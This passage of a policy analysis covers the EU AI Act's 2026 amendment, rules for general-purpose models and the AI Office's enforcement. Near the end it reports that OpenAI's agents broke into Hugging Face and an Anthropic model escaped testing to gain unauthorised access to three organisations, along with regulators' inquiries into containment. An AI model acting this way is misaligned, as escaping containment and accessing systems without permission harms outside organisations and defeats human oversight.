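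The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, had a similar objection. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, the March draft made assessments of fundamental-rights risks optional. The same article describes a letter sent to von der Leyen on 25 June 2025 by Russell, Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and more than 40 academics and civil-society organisations. They warned that the main providers had drastically cut back their transparency and the rigour of their safety testing. This was the safety groups' concern, but it also appealed to people mainly interested in rights. CeSIA is not known to have signed the letter.

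ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks* is probably about the same letter, which the Dutch organisation's president, Catelijne Muller, had signed. Muller rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, as CeSIA would a year later, but she did so on the grounds that AI had never been exempt from the law. She argued that a car must not hit people whether a human or a computer is driving, and that discrimination is illegal either way. Unlike CeSIA's comparison with aviation, this argument does not depend on showing that rules help an industry grow. However, an opponent could reply that if existing law already applies, AI's need for its own law is less obvious.

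By August 2026 the European Commission officially recognised both kinds of danger. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must address, alongside loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Providers may still examine discrimination less carefully than help with weapons, but the listing gives rights groups a reason to care how the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI.

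The two camps agreed most closely that companies should not be left to judge themselves. Amnesty and its co-signatories wanted a public record of companies that had declared their own systems exempt, and CeSIA and its partners wanted the EU to check what model providers said about their tests. Benifei and The Future Society supported both camps. Benifei defended fundamental rights in the March 2025 letter and joined CeSIA's letter in July 2026, while The Future Society signed the rights groups' letter of July 2025 and CeSIA's of November 2026.

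Still, legislators could satisfy one camp without helping the other, because the two sets of duties have separate dates and mostly separate supervisors. The rights groups have since gained a formal role in advising on the Act. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as co-chair for non-commercial interests. Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, was one of the four drafters of the July 2025 letter. The Commission must consult the forum if it writes the common specifications that CeSIA asked for.

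## What happened to the deadlines and to the rules for general-purpose models?

The EU postponed the high-risk duties to the latest dates the Commission had proposed and kept the original schedule for the duties on general-purpose models. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

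### How the postponement became law

The European Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties approved the postponement on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March and then had to agree on a text with the Council. The negotiators expected to finish in late April but disagreed over Annex I, the list of product laws, as Mondaq reports. On 7 May they reached a deal that removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules but kept toys, radio equipment and medical devices in it.

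Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Until publication, companies could not be certain that the August deadline would move.

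The legislators' main change to the timetable was to drop the Commission's conditional start and keep only the final dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Companies no longer risk an early start, and slow work on the standards can no longer delay the deadline. But if the standards are late again, only another amending law can give companies more time, and CeSIA had warned about repeat requests for delay.

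| What CeSIA criticised | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement of the high-risk duties | Start after a Commission decision, with final dates | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Companies exempting their own systems without public registration | Registration abolished | Registration kept, with two fewer items of information |
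| Easier rules for generative AI | Existing systems to mark their output by 2 February 2027 | Existing systems to mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| Failure to write provisional rules under Article 41 | No commitment to use Article 41 | Article 41 unchanged and still optional |

On registration, the legislators largely sided with the critics. A recital describes registration of self-exempted systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers must still enter these systems in the EU database and state which ground for exemption they rely on. They no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons or list the member states where the system is available, as points 7 and 9 of the list of required information in the 2024 Act had demanded. A journalist or campaigner can therefore still find out which companies have exempted themselves, but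 not why they thought the exemption applied or where the system is in use. Authorities can still demand the full reasoning.

The legislators also cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to four. New systems have had to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and older ones since 2 December. More than 180 organisations had signed the voluntary code on marking and labelling by early August, according to the European Commission.

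Article 41 remains, although DIGITALEUROPE had asked for its deletion. Under a recital, the Commission should have standards, common specifications and other support ready in time, but recitals do not create duties. The Commission's narrower binding duties are to ask the standards bodies for joint standards covering the AI Act and product law, publish guidelines for makers of regulated products by 1 August 2027, and publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The guidelines are due a year before the product rules apply. The monitoring guidance is due only three months before the rules for listed uses apply, whereas DIGITALEUROPE says companies need twelve months to absorb a new standard.

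### Other changes to the high-risk rules

The regulation also makes lasting changes to the high-risk rules. An AI component that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI Act requirements. It may do this only if overall protection does not fall. The way the Commission applies that condition will heavily affect how much the high-risk rules shrink.

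Industry did not get everything it asked for. DIGITALEUROPE wanted data-protection assessments to replace the Act's fundamental-rights assessments, but companies may only refer to their data-protection assessments or copy relevant parts into the fundamental-rights ones. The Commission wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must still take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

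The legislators chose a temporary fix for the shortage of outside assessors. Assessment bodies already approved under product law may check high-risk AI in products covered by that law for 18 months, until late January 2028, and must apply for approval under the AI Act during that time. This would have eased one of the problems behind the campaign for delay, but the arrangement ends six months before the new deadline for products.

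Public bodies that protect fundamental rights must now request companies' AI Act documents through the authorities that supervise the market. Those authorities must respond without undue delay, and the rights bodies keep any right they have under other laws to approach companies directly. The extra step could matter where the market authority is short of staff. Amnesty International and its co-signatories had opposed weakening the rights bodies' powers.

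### What Articles 53 to 55 require

The regulation does not amend Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for providers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released later get no grace period.

Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation, which the authorities can ask to see, must cover how the provider built and tested the model. The summary can help authors and publishers find out whether their work was included.

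Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a laboratory with a US address is still subject to the regulator's authority.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The tests must include attempts to make the model misbehave.

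A model can come under Article 55 because of the computing power used to train it or because the Commission designates it. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt a designation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, and the alert also lets the Commission request documents and evaluate the model.

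### What following the Code of Practice achieves

Articles 53 and 55 are almost as general as the high-risk requirements. For example, they do not specify how many tests are enough or how a company should decide that a risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice supplies this detail, much as harmonised standards are meant to do for high-risk systems. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that most leading Western laboratories have signed the Code, with the notable exception of Meta.

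Signing the Code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. A company may rely on the Code to show that it complies, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that the Code creates no presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach. A company that has not signed has the same duties and must show that its own methods are adequate.

The regulation also adopts the Commission's proposal to give up its power to make the Code generally valid across the EU. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. It can enforce the Act against Meta but cannot make the company follow the Code.

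The Code partly addresses CeSIA's complaint that the Act requires no independent evaluation of AI models. The European Commission lists external evaluations as one way providers can demonstrate compliance under the Code, and has been working on rules for who is qualified and independent enough to carry them out. But the Code is voluntary, so CeSIA was right that the Act itself does not require independent evaluation.

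### The AI Office's wider remit

The Omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models, but it gave the AI Office more products to supervise. As the Commission had proposed, the office is now the sole supervisor of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The legislators added systems built on that model by another company in the same group. Otherwise, a laboratory could have kept a product under national supervision by selling it through a subsidiary.

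ChatGPT, for example, runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office supervises it. If an unrelated firm builds a customer-service chatbot on one of those models, a national authority supervises the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model. National authorities also continue to supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

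For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. If a national authority reports a suspected breach, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. These powers apply to finished systems and add to the Commission's separate powers over models.

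It is less clear whether the office will have enough people. The regulation requires "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, Agence Europe). McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new team at 38 people.

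### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if its model complies with the rules. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must grant access to their models and how they can defend themselves before the Commission fines them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

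The Commission first used these powers in late August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had sent formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models but did not name them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects:

- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' advice;
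- how they monitor the use of their models after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. By then, the duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for more than a year.

The two most serious cases happened before the powers took effect. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies on 31 July. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests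 for information on how the companies test and contain their models, according to Euronews reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

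### Does the Act cover models that escape during testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and in October legal experts doubted that the Act covered them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

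Article 55 partly supports the Commission's position, because it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company could reply that this duty begins only once the model is on the market. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on the market. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act has a large gap, since a model can evidently attack outsiders before it is on the market.

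The dates may also make it harder to fine companies over the incidents. Articles 53 to 55 already applied when the incidents happened, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. It would have a stronger case if it found that a company's risk assessment or security was still inadequate after 2 August.

### Disagreement over the Commission's pace and priorities

The Commission says in its defence that it starts with cooperation and turns to formal powers when cooperation fails. The AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which it discusses a company's methods and asks for clarification. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In October the EU also insisted that the Act was powerful enough, because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large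 fines or bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (2026).

Before August, the Commission had little choice but to rely on companies' goodwill. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. In August the Commission gained the power to insist, and it sent its first formal requests within four weeks. That is reasonably quick for a new regulator, but four months after gaining its powers it had still only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Companies release new generations of models every few months, so a year-long investigation could end with findings about a model that few people still use.

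CeSIA and its partners wanted tougher enforcement, but others worried more about what the Commission would enforce. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not devote its resources solely to cyberattacks and loss of control, and should also check whether providers had considered fundamental rights. The August requests give her some reason for concern, because they covered copyright as well as security, but none of the subjects Virkkunen described specifically concerned discrimination or other fundamental rights.

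Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, wanted the AI Office to use its limited capacity in line with the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms, and to avoid "niche concerns". The office has a few dozen safety specialists to supervise some of the world's richest companies, so it probably can't satisfy all of these critics.

The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal MEP, warned that it could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Next Web reported that President Trump had already threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so fining either company under the AI Act could bring a similar threat.
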